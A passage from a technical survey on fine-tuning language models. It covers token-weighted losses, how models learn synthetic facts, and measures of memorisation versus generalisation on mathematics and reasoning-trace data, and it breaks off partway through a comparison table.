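Suppose the model assigns 10% probability to a correct content token and 50% to a half-learned template token. Under the usual loss, −log p, the gradients on their logits have sizes 0.9 and 0.5, so the content token's is almost twice as large. Under a loss of 1 − p, the sizes are 0.09 and 0.25, so the content token's is about a third as large. The 1 − p loss would therefore make the template shortcut worse whenever the model starts out assigning the correct answer a low probability.

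Li and colleagues' results depend on how much the model knew beforehand, which they measure by the average probability it gives to the target tokens before fine-tuning:

| Task | Model | Average probability before training | Score with −log p | Score with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Figfont puzzles (letters drawn with text characters) | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

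They argue that in mathematics, many of the unlikely tokens in long worked solutions are noise, and a capable model is better off ignoring them. On the puzzles, the unlikely tokens are what the model needs to learn. Templated data make this test harder to apply because the average covers every token. A model that already writes fluent JSON can assign a high average probability to a dataset of JSON replies even if it cannot predict the values in the fields.

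The advantage in mathematics also doesn't always hold. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested DFT, which Li and colleagues describe as essentially equivalent to 1 − p. On mathematics, DFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 63.5 with DFT and 69.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. One likely reason is that Diao and colleagues trained on solutions by a much stronger model and kept only those with correct answers, so there was less noise to ignore. Their models had also already been through instruction training.

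Diao and colleagues' own method uses entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. They multiply each token's loss by the entropy of the prediction, scaled from 0 to 1, so a confident prediction gets a weight near zero even if it is wrong. They aim to stop fine-tuning from overwriting what the model knows, since confident mistakes produce the largest gradients.

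On tool use, entropy weights mainly reduced forgetting. Qwen3-4B scored 60.5 on BFCL before training, 61.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.8 with entropy weights. Its average on general benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 74.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 77.5 with entropy weights. A cutoff can't simply replace the weights. When Diao and colleagues removed the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the mathematics average dropped to 65.6, below the untrained model's 68.3. Low entropy is therefore a poor guide to which tokens can be removed, even though well-learned template tokens always have it.

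### JSON and function calls

In function-call data with written reasoning, the reasoning can take up far more of the loss than the function call does. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FunReason*, counted an average of 351 tokens of reasoning and 31 tokens of function call per example, so the reasoning gets 92% of the weight in an ordinary loss. They averaged the loss separately for each part and tried different weights. Accuracy on real-world requests was highest when the reasoning had less than its default share, but fell when the share was too small.

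The full method raised the BFCL score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 81.9 to 83.7, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 73.0 to 74.6. Hao and colleagues also retrained the models on their own corrected outputs, so the weights may account for only part of the gain. The difference in forgetting was much larger. On HumanEval, a programming test, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 86.6% to 47.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 84.1% with the full method.

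A few tokens in a function name can decide which function a model calls. In *TL-Training*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that when models chose the wrong function, its name often began like the right one. Correcting the first wrong token was enough to get the right function. They therefore gave up to nine times the normal weight to the first token of a name and to later tokens where similar names could be confused. On RoTBench, this change alone raised the share of fully correct calls from 38.1% to 48.6%, which is 11 more correct calls out of 105. On ToolAlpaca, it added one correct call out of 114.

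The strongest recent evidence that dilution can harm learning comes from Islam, Alam and Surdeanu's *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about a user's prompt and then write a JSON object that labels it safe or unsafe and lists the incriminating words. Their loss averages the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the JSON syntax separately, then adds the averages with fixed weights, so a one-word label can count as much as hundreds of words of reasoning.

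With each of two styles of reasoning, the new loss beat the standard one in 17 of 18 comparisons. In one case, a model trained on ToxicChat to write only the JSON scored 81.3 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When trained to reason before writing the JSON, it scored 52.6 with the standard loss and 83.3 with separate averages. The full loss also has a term that aligns the reasoning with the answer, but removing it changed no score by more than four points in the version with the more elaborate reasoning.

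Reasoning text probably does more harm than brackets because prose never becomes fully predictable, so its tokens keep producing gradients long after those from the syntax have faded. Islam and colleagues could also safely give the syntax little weight, because their software allows the model to write only valid JSON when it answers. The models that Ye and colleagues trained with regular expressions may not have had this constraint.

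Enforcing the format in this way, called constrained decoding, does not improve the content. In *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning documents into JSON, it raised the share of outputs with a valid structure by 3.1 points but lowered exact match by 4.1. Fine-tuning on the study's own dataset raised validity by 7.1 points, the accuracy of the values by 21.9 and exact match by 36.2. With the same settings, fine-tuning on three other text-to-JSON datasets lowered both validity and accuracy. One of them lowered validity by 47.9 points, so fine-tuning does not always teach even the format correctly.

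Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own outputs, have started to change token weights during training. *ResT* (2025) gives format tokens a high weight early in training and later shifts it to the arguments of the call. This matches the order of learning described in *RL-Struct* (2025), where models learn JSON syntax quickly and then improve more slowly on content. Extra weight on the arguments doesn't always help. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), multiplying the reward on argument values by 1.5 or 3 improved training with the GRPO algorithm but destabilised it with PPO.

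## Synthetic biographies: text recalled almost perfectly, questions left unanswered

Separating content tokens from template tokens makes training metrics more informative, but a model can predict the content tokens almost perfectly and still be unable to use the content. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) showed this in a controlled experiment that has influenced much of the later work on teaching facts to language models.

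They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. Each person had one six-sentence biography, which always gave the facts in that order. A program picked one of about 50 templates for each sentence, so one biography might say "was born on" and another "came into this world on". The full name appeared only in the first sentence, and the other five used a pronoun.

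Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on these biographies, going through them about 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The training data included everyone's biography, so it contained every answer.

The model's accuracy on the tokens of the six facts in the biographies was above 99%. Fine-tuning could teach it to answer nearly all the questions about half of the people, but exact match on questions about the other half averaged 9.7%. Some of those correct answers may be guesses, since a model that always answers "New York" is right about the city of work 13.7% of the time. Exact match was higher, at 33%, for the birth date, which was always the first fact after the name. Guessing can't explain that figure, because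 there are 67,200 possible dates.

A larger model trained for longer (682 million parameters, 1,350 passes through the biographies) failed in the same way. Forgetting is not a good explanation for the failure, because accuracy rose only slightly with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

Leaving template tokens out of the metric would not have exposed this failure, because the 99% is already an accuracy on content tokens. Giving content tokens more weight in the loss would not have helped, since their loss was already close to zero. The usual comparison with held-out examples would not have exposed the failure either. The facts are random, so nothing a model learns about 100,000 people helps it predict someone else's employer.

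### What the model used in place of the name

To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal state, the list of numbers the model computes at each token, while the model stays almost entirely frozen. If a probe can predict a person's employer from the state at some token, the model has already retrieved the employer by that point.

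Probes were placed just before each of the six facts. The probe immediately before the employer identified it 99.5% of the time. One sentence earlier, when the model had already read the name, birth date, birth city and university, a probe identified the employer only 2.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common employer would be right 1.5% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model had learned something closer to "the person born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta" than to "Anya works at Meta". This works just as well on the training text. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, the date and city together uniquely identify more than 99% of the people. In a biography, the model has always seen the earlier facts by the time it predicts the employer, but a question gives it only the name.

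The low reading doesn't prove this by itself, because the model might have stored the employer under the name and looked it up only when it reached a phrase like "had a professional role at". A variant of the experiment makes this explanation less likely. Allen-Zhu and Li grouped the sentences into three pairs, kept the order within each pair fixed and shuffled the pairs. The birth city then became much easier to read once the birth date had appeared, although the two facts were statistically unrelated. They also trained probes on the model's state after it had read only a name. Across versions of the dataset, these probes' accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions.

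Zucchet and colleagues observed the link to the name forming during training. Their biographies repeat the name in every sentence and put the sentences in random order. While the loss on the facts was at its plateau, the model began to draw more on the name whenever it was about to predict a fact. It did this through attention, the mechanism by which a model takes information from earlier tokens. They then trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, and the new model's loss had no plateau. The original model had therefore been making progress during the plateau that didn't show up in its loss.

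### Changing the order helps more than changing the words

If earlier facts have taken the place of the name, shuffling the sentences should help, because the name is then the only information that always comes before the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li tested several ways of varying the biographies:

| Training text for each person | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
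| One biography, random order | 4.4% |
| Five versions, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five versions, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five versions, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

The total amount of training was the same in every case, so the model saw each of the five versions about 108 times, compared with 540 times for the single biography. Rewording alone helped less than reordering, probably because the same facts still come before the employer. Giving each person a single random order made the results slightly worse. The order then differs from one person to the next, but each person's employer still follows the same facts every time.

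Replacing the pronouns with the full name also changed how the model stored the facts. With five reworded biographies in a fixed order, a probe just before the birth date could recover the employer for 5.5% of people, compared with 98.1% when every sentence used the full name. It could then recover the city of work for only 58.8%. The employer fully determines the city, so the model could link the city to the employer instead of the name.

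A model can learn to answer questions about people with only one biography each if other people in the training text have several. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five reworded and reordered biographies each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on the original people, each of whom still had one biography in a random order. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and did the same for everyone else. The gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format. Adding Wikipedia articles and books to the training text had no such effect.

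### Training on questions and biographies together

Models also answered questions more accurately when their original training included questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch on one fixed-order biography of each person, mixed with questions about half of the people. It correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

The model's accuracy rose in an unusual order: first on the questions it was training on, then on the biographies of the same people, only later on the biographies of the other half of the people, and finally on the questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for the test. A question puts the name next to the answer with no other facts in between, so a model that starts with questions has to use the name from the start.

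Questions made up 80% of the training text in this experiment, whereas the original Llama took 2% of its from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The result shows that the biographies contain enough information for a model to learn from, but few developers would train on so many questions.

### Large pretrained models fail less badly

A model trained only on biographies in one order is an extreme case. Pretraining data describes the same people and places in many wordings and orders, and it includes many questions. The celebrity result suggests that this should help pretrained models with new facts too.

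Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested this with Llama 2. They trained it on Wikipedia articles about 2023 films until its perplexity on the articles reached 1, or zero loss. They also fine-tuned it on questions about other articles, then asked about the films:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
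| Articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| No training, article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The gap between recall and use is still large, but much smaller than in the small models, which failed almost completely. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions and varied documents in Llama 2's pretraining. Their best method trains on questions first, then on questions and articles together, and finally on the new articles. It raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score to 62.7%.

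Question accuracy kept improving as the loss fell and perplexity approached 1, so the model would have learned less if training had stopped early. But runs that reached a perplexity of 1 differed in question accuracy. More passes or a higher learning rate usually gave better answers, as long as the learning rate wasn't too high.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, report a much more favourable result. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise invented facts in a single meaningless format, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stands for "mother". After 20 passes, the model answered 36% of normally worded questions correctly. They then fine-tuned it once on half of the facts in one ordinary wording, and accuracy rose to 76%. Seven other models of 1 to 14 billion parameters also improved.

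In Wu and colleagues' format, only a placeholder separates the name from the answer, so the model has no other facts to tie the answer to. This helps explain why their result seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's. But the birth date was in a similarly good position in the biographies and still reached only 33%, so Qwen's pretraining probably helped as well.

The results also show that training can remain useful well after accuracy on the memorised text stops rising, so this accuracy can be a misleading signal for when to stop. On one set of 100 facts about authors, the model recalled everything in the memorised format after 6 passes and still did after 20. Fine-tuning from the 6-pass checkpoint gave 89% accuracy on new wordings, while fine-tuning from the 20-pass checkpoint gave 98%. The average probability of the correct answer under those wordings rose from 0.41 to 0.69.

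The idea behind the probes also applies to larger models. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) studied eleven pretrained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. It took 70 known relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. For example, every place in Europe might have a crab as its emblem in a fictional novel. The models were fine-tuned on the emblems of some places and tested on others. A model that has learned that Paris has a crab should be able to work out the emblem of Munich, even though the rule is not stated in its training data.

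Every model reached 100% accuracy on the places it was trained on, so training accuracy could not show which relations would carry over to new places. Across relations, performance on new places correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92) with how well a linear probe could read the original answer (Europe, for instance) from the model's state at the name before fine-tuning. It correlated less strongly (0.63 to 0.74) with the model's ability to state the original fact.

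The models' mistakes were consistent with this. When a model gave the wrong animal, the continent corresponding to that animal was among the probe's top three answers 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% by chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the wrong answers. Most errors remain unexplained. The evidence is also correlational, because Mehri and Schütze did not change how the models stored anything. Allen-Zhu and Li provide better evidence of cause, because they changed the training text and saw both the probe results and the models' answers change.

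Fine-tuning a pretrained model on new facts can also damage what it already knows. When Zucchet and colleagues took a model that knew one set of invented people and fine-tuned it on new ones, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Before fine-tuning, the model gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, so much of the early drop in training loss in such a run may come from the model becoming less confident. Mixing the old biographies into the training data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that models lost older knowledge as they improved on new articles.

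### Rewriting the facts before training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences about fictional celebrities that gave the name first and the description second. They then gave the model a description and had it choose among four names. Its accuracy was near zero, compared with 25% for random choice, because it almost always chose names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence.

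With the whole training set in its prompt, the model got nearly every answer right. Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to improve the fine-tuning set by having a language model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the original text, which they added to it. Accuracy after fine-tuning then rose to about the same level as with the data in the prompt.

They also found that splitting documents into separate sentences can improve fine-tuning, because it breaks up correlations between the sentences. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, since a fact that stands alone can't depend on the facts before it. But on a richer dataset about categories of animals and objects, splitting made ordinary fine-tuning worse.

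*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares repetition with variety in newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. One group trained on a single repeated statement of each fact, and another on restatements, questions and implications. After repetition, the models often gave approximately correct answers, but their strict accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points below their lenient accuracy. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. More repetition kept recall high but did not consistently help the models apply a fact or combine it with others. The varied examples included questions and implications as well as restatements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

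The same pattern appears even when the model's parameters don't change. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained only a KV cache, the internal states that a model normally computes from its prompt, to stand in for a long document such as a company's annual report. When they trained the cache to predict the raw document, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of questions. When they trained it on conversations the model had generated about the document, the model did about as well as with the full document in the prompt, using a small fraction of the memory.

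Varied text was only part of the reason. The training objective was also different: the model learned to imitate the predictions it makes with the document in context. On a test of translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, training with this objective gave a score of 33.5, compared with 24.9 for ordinary next-token training on the same conversations. Generating the conversations with five kinds of prompt instead of one raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0.

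The amount of rewriting needed depends on the model and the training setup. In *SPA* (2026), a study of ways to add knowledge to models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.2% on questions about Wikipedia passages after training on five generated texts per passage, and more texts gave better results. But *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. When the original text was repeated, the larger models improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases, they kept improving for about 40 exposures. Large training batches, which mix in more general text at each step, prevented most of this decline even without paraphrases.

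That result is hard to reconcile with the 124-million-parameter model's improvement from 9.7% to 96.6%. The results may differ because the two experiments fixed different problems. Paraphrasing kept the larger models from overfitting to repeated text, while Allen-Zhu and Li's biggest gains came from reordering, which removed a misleading pattern from the data. A developer whose documents always list the same facts in the same order should probably try shuffling them before paying for paraphrases.

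Paraphrasing can be expensive because specialised documents seldom repeat a fact and good paraphrases usually require a powerful model. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) create variety more cheaply by randomly corrupting the input text during training, so that the model never sees exactly the same context twice. This method outperformed ordinary training across several datasets and model families.

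The fine-tuning questions need variety too. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves for a simplified model that fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact, but does have to cover enough of the phrasings the training text used for the facts. If it covers too few, the model may be unable to retrieve facts it has stored. Covering enough is harder when the text uses more phrasings overall, but easier when it states each fact in several of them.

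## School mathematics: equal training accuracy, different test accuracy

A model can learn an invented person's employer only by memorising it, but the worked solution to a mathematics problem shows a method that applies to other problems. A model fine-tuned on worked solutions can therefore lower its training loss by memorising them or by learning the method.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B, on problems with written solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems from school competitions. Over 52 runs, they varied the learning rate by a factor of up to 1,000, the number of epochs (passes through the data) from 1 to 12, and the amount of data from a quarter of the set to all of it. Several runs reached near-perfect accuracy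 on the training problems, but their accuracy on the test problems differed widely.

Kang and colleagues scored only the final answers in solutions that the models wrote themselves, so template tokens can't explain why models with equal training accuracy differ in test accuracy, but memorisation of the training solutions can.

Barron and White (2025) report an extreme case in *Too Big to Think*. They trained four tiny models from scratch on sums and differences of single digits, leaving out the four expressions that combine 5 and 7, such as 5 + 7. All four models learned the training expressions. The smallest, with about 1,500 parameters, also got the missing ones right in all 40 attempts, while each of the others failed in all 40. One of the larger models got a couple of the missing additions right early in training but later lost the ability. Four expressions make a very small test, and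 even the smallest model hadn't learned to add in general, since it got every addition wrong when one of the numbers was above 9.

### Solving a problem before memorising its solution

Kang and colleagues wanted a measure that distinguishes runs with the same training accuracy. Their measure, pre-memorisation accuracy, relies on the fact that a mathematics problem has one correct answer but many correct solutions.

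In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The target solution begins "Natalia sold 48/2". Partway through training, a model may instead begin "In May, Natalia sold half as many clips as in April" and still arrive at 72, solving the problem in its own words. Later it may reproduce the target word for word, and a correct answer is then no longer evidence that it can solve the problem. The models went through both stages on some training problems, but on others they gave only wrong answers until they began to copy the target.

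To detect copying, Kang and colleagues compute the perplexity of the target solution after each epoch. They count the problem as memorised once the perplexity has fallen to a threshold p or below. (In one sentence they write the inequality the wrong way round, but their formula is clear.) They also sample solutions from the model and record the share with the right answer. If Aₘ is that share after epoch m and Pₘ is the perplexity, then:

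masked accuracy after epoch m = Aₘ if Pₘ > p, otherwise 0

pre-memorisation accuracy after epoch m = the smaller of Aₘ and the highest masked accuracy so far

Here is how this works for one problem, with invented numbers and a threshold of 1.5:

| Epoch | Correct samples | Perplexity of the target | Masked accuracy | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 2.2 | 60% | 60% |
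| 3 | 50% | 1.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.3 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 1.1 | 0% | 60% |

In epoch 3, the result drops to 50% because it can't exceed the model's current accuracy. From epoch 4 the problem counts as memorised, so the result returns to 60% but goes no higher, even though accuracy rises to 100%. If the model had got another problem right in only 10% of samples before memorising its solution, the result for that problem would be 10%. Training accuracy would be 100% on both problems, but their average pre-memorisation accuracy would be 35%. The average over the whole training set is the predicted test accuracy.

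### How good the prediction is

Across runs and checkpoints, pre-memorisation accuracy was close to test accuracy. R², the share of the variation in test accuracy that it explains, was 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.95 on MATH for Llama, and 0.97 and 0.88 for Gemma. Kang and colleagues also tested three older methods of predicting the gap between training and test accuracy, using Llama on GSM8K. The correlation with the true gap was 0.98 for pre-memorisation accuracy and between −0.72 and 0.59 for the older methods.

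Some of this fit is almost guaranteed, because the data include early checkpoints and runs with very low learning rates, which had presumably memorised little. If a model has memorised nothing, its pre-memorisation accuracy is its training accuracy, which should match its test accuracy because the training and test problems came from the same source. The harder cases are the runs with near-perfect training accuracy, and R² does not show how well the measure does on those alone.

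The threshold also depends on the test results. For each combination of model and dataset, Kang and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy. A threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked for other runs, and one chosen on half of the test problems worked for the other half, so the method is not entirely circular. But a developer needs test problems to set the threshold, and could use them to measure test accuracy directly.

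Measuring test accuracy directly also takes less computation. Pre-memorisation accuracy requires sampling solutions to GSM8K's training problems (about 7,500) after every epoch, while test accuracy requires solutions to the test problems (about 1,300) only at the checkpoints the developer cares about. Using a subset of the training problems would reduce the computation, but the developer would still need checkpoints from throughout the run. At a high learning rate, a model may go from failing a problem to memorising its solution within one epoch, and pre-memorisation accuracy then doesn't capture anything the model could do in between.

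When a templated reply has only one correct wording, a model that has learned the task and a model that has memorised the examples both give the target a perplexity near 1, so the measure cannot distinguish them. Even a model that has learned only the template can fall below the threshold. In the earlier 20-token example, such a model has a loss of 0.23, or a perplexity of 1.26, so a threshold of 1.5 would count every example as memorised. Computing perplexity on the content tokens alone would prevent this, but it would still not separate learning from memorising.

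### Changing the first words of the solution

A simpler test needs only the final model. Kang and colleagues tested one model trained on GSM8K and one trained on MATH, both for six epochs, by giving them training problems followed by the first words of a solution, either "First" or "We know that". The target solutions begin differently, so the model can't recite them. A model that can solve the problem should be able to continue from the new opening.

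Both models had near-perfect accuracy on the unchanged problems but did significantly worse with the new openings. Accuracy fell much more on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. This is better evidence for the measure than the R² values are, because Kang and colleagues had not tuned the threshold to predict these results.

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, repeated the test on problems that the model had not trained on. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on MetaMathQA, a large set of problems derived from GSM8K and MATH, and compared its accuracy on the GSM8K test set after 3 and 10 epochs:

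| Opening of the solution | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| "First, …" | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| "Today, …" | 72.0% | 70.3% |
| "We understand …" | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| "That's a great question! …" | 73.6% | 72.5% |

On average, the new openings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points after 3 epochs of training and by 4 points after 10. The effect is modest, but the model trained for longer scored lower with all four openings despite scoring slightly higher without them. A drop in accuracy does not by itself prove memorisation, since "Today" lowered accuracy by 3.6 points even after 3 epochs. Comparing a drop on training problems with the drop on held-out problems, where the model has no solution to recite, helps a developer interpret it.

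The test also works in principle for templated replies. A developer could start the reply to a film review with "Overall, this reviewer's opinion was" and check whether the model still produces the right word. A failure would be ambiguous because the model might have learned to classify reviews but be unable to give the answer outside its usual format.

### Finding the problems that need more data

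Scores for individual problems can also help a developer decide what training data to add. In each of five rounds, Kang and colleagues used a GPT model to reword training problems with a pre-memorisation accuracy below 75%, added the new versions to the training set, retrained the model and updated the scores. With Llama3 8B on GSM8K, this method reached the same test accuracy as rewording problems at random, using half as many examples. With DeepSeekMath 7B on the easier levels of MATH, it needed two thirds as many.

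It also did better than choosing problems by solution length, official difficulty level or a score called Instruction-Following Difficulty. That score is the target's perplexity given the question divided by its perplexity without the question, so it is similar to comparing a model's loss with the no-input loss. The method needs fewer examples, but each round requires another training run and more sampled solutions.

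### Memorisation before the best validation results

After a model memorises a solution, its answers to that problem are no longer informative, but it may still be learning. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, studied this overlap between memorisation and learning in eight models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 5,000 examples of a non-mathematical task, such as classification, question answering or summarisation. After each epoch, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and counted the example as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 20 tokens.

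Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation loss or task performance reached its best value. With ordinary checkpoint selection, Pythia 2.8B memorised 12% of the examples and Llama3 70B memorised 26%. Slack and Al Moubayed then tried stopping training earlier, once the model's output shared too many sequences of four to six tokens with the training text. This more than halved memorisation. They describe the harm as minimal, but task performance ended up 7 to 9% below its best. The models were apparently still learning the tasks while they memorised the examples.

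Other experiments had similar results. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), fine-tuning on clinical data increased memorisation, and diagnostic accuracy on test cases was highest after the seventh of ten epochs. Models trained on long reasoning traces can keep improving until they have completely memorised the training data. Memorisation alone is therefore a poor reason to stop training, unless the data are private.

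Slack and Al Moubayed also found that models memorised medical phrases, questions and lists of names the most, and financial text, news and reviews the least. They suggest that the text in the first group is more templated and repeats many identical phrases for the model to learn. But their test can't distinguish a memorised example from a learned template. If hundreds of medical abstracts contain the same 20-token phrase, a model can complete it without having memorised any particular abstract. Running the same test on held-out examples would show how much of the copying comes from the template.

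### When validation loss rises and accuracy does not fall

Ruan and colleagues found that validation loss can be a misleading guide to when to stop training. Between epochs 3 and 10, their model's perplexity on the GSM8K test solutions rose roughly 4.5-fold while its accuracy went from 75.6% to 76.4%. A lower learning rate only delayed the rise. After 20 epochs at a tenth of the original rate, perplexity had reached 16 and accuracy was still above 70%.

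Ruan and colleagues attribute this to the many valid ways of solving a problem. The model assigns a very high probability to its own way of writing a solution and a low probability to the reference solution, but it still gets the right answer. The same pattern appeared on HumanEval, a programming test, where accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.6% between epochs 2 and 10 as perplexity more than doubled. They also cite GPQA, a science test with four options per question, but accuracy on it never exceeded the 25% expected from guessing.

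Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, even when only one answer is correct. Suppose a model fills a slot correctly and with near certainty 80% of the time, and gives the right value a probability of 10% the rest of the time. Its average loss on that slot is 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.46. If it becomes more confident in its mistakes and the 10% drops to 1%, the loss doubles to 0.92 and accuracy stays at 80%.

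The extra epochs also made the model's solutions less varied, so it gained less from several attempts at the same problem. Its average score on six other benchmarks fell from 60.2 to 58.1. Kang and colleagues' measure predicts accuracy on similar problems, so it could miss a decline on different ones. But almost half of the fall in the average came from one multiple-choice test, on which the score went from 17.9 to 12.0. Both scores are below what guessing among four options would give, so the model may have struggled more with the answer format than with the questions.

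Developers may choose different checkpoints depending on which metric they use. In one comparison, validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2 and validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The later checkpoint scored 1.3 points higher on GSM8K and MATH but 2.7 points lower on the other benchmarks. With PiSSA, a different fine-tuning method, the later checkpoint scored 3 points higher on GSM8K and MATH and no worse on the others. Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose validation perplexity is within a set range. They also averaged the parameters of the epoch 3 and epoch 10 models, and the resulting model outperformed both, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4 on the other benchmarks.

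### Following the model's internal routing

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) tried to track generalisation without a test set by looking inside a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each training text, they listed the experts that contributed most in each layer. They then counted the changes needed to turn one text's list into another's, and called this number the pathway distance.

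They applied this to ten checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, using texts on which the loss had already levelled off. After that point, related texts came to use more similar sequences of experts, and benchmark accuracy rose. In mathematics, the matching benchmark questions became reliably correct 120,000 to 485,000 training steps after the loss had settled. These are the correlations with benchmark accuracy:

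| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

A useful loss would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, and none of these does. A second routing measure, the consistency of a text's pathway from one layer to the next, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But the published formula gives higher values to less consistent pathways, which conflicts with those positive correlations.

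With ten checkpoints at most, any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly. Li, Fan and Zhou have some evidence against this explanation, because the distance between mathematics texts and code texts fluctuated rather than declining steadily. They also found the same pattern in a much smaller model they trained themselves.

Li, Fan and Zhou define memorisation very loosely, though. For the chemistry texts, they tried loss thresholds of 1.5 to 2.0 nats (a perplexity of 4.5 to 7.4), at which a model is far from able to recite a text. Pretraining also covers most texts only about once, so the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it. Fine-tuning often repeats a few thousand replies several times, but they did not test whether routing predicts accuracy in that setting. Their method also requires a router, so it does not work on dense models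 such as Llama3 8B.

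## Long reasoning traces: lower loss with worse results, memorisation with better ones

The worked solutions in GSM8K are a few sentences long, but current reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, includes false starts, checks and changes of plan. Developers often fine-tune a smaller model (the student) on the traces of a stronger one (the teacher).

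Reasoning traces have no fixed template, but most of their tokens are still easy to predict, so an average over tokens can mislead here too. Two studies from early 2026 found very different flaws in the usual metrics. In one, the students with the lower training loss solved fewer problems. In the other, students solved more problems as they came closer to memorising their training data.

### The same problems, two teachers

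*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compares two sets of traces for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one set and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the other. The researchers kept only traces that ended in the correct answer. They fine-tuned four students on each set, with the same settings and about the same number of steps, and tested them on five collections of competition problems:

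| Student | Average score, R1 traces | Average score, gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |

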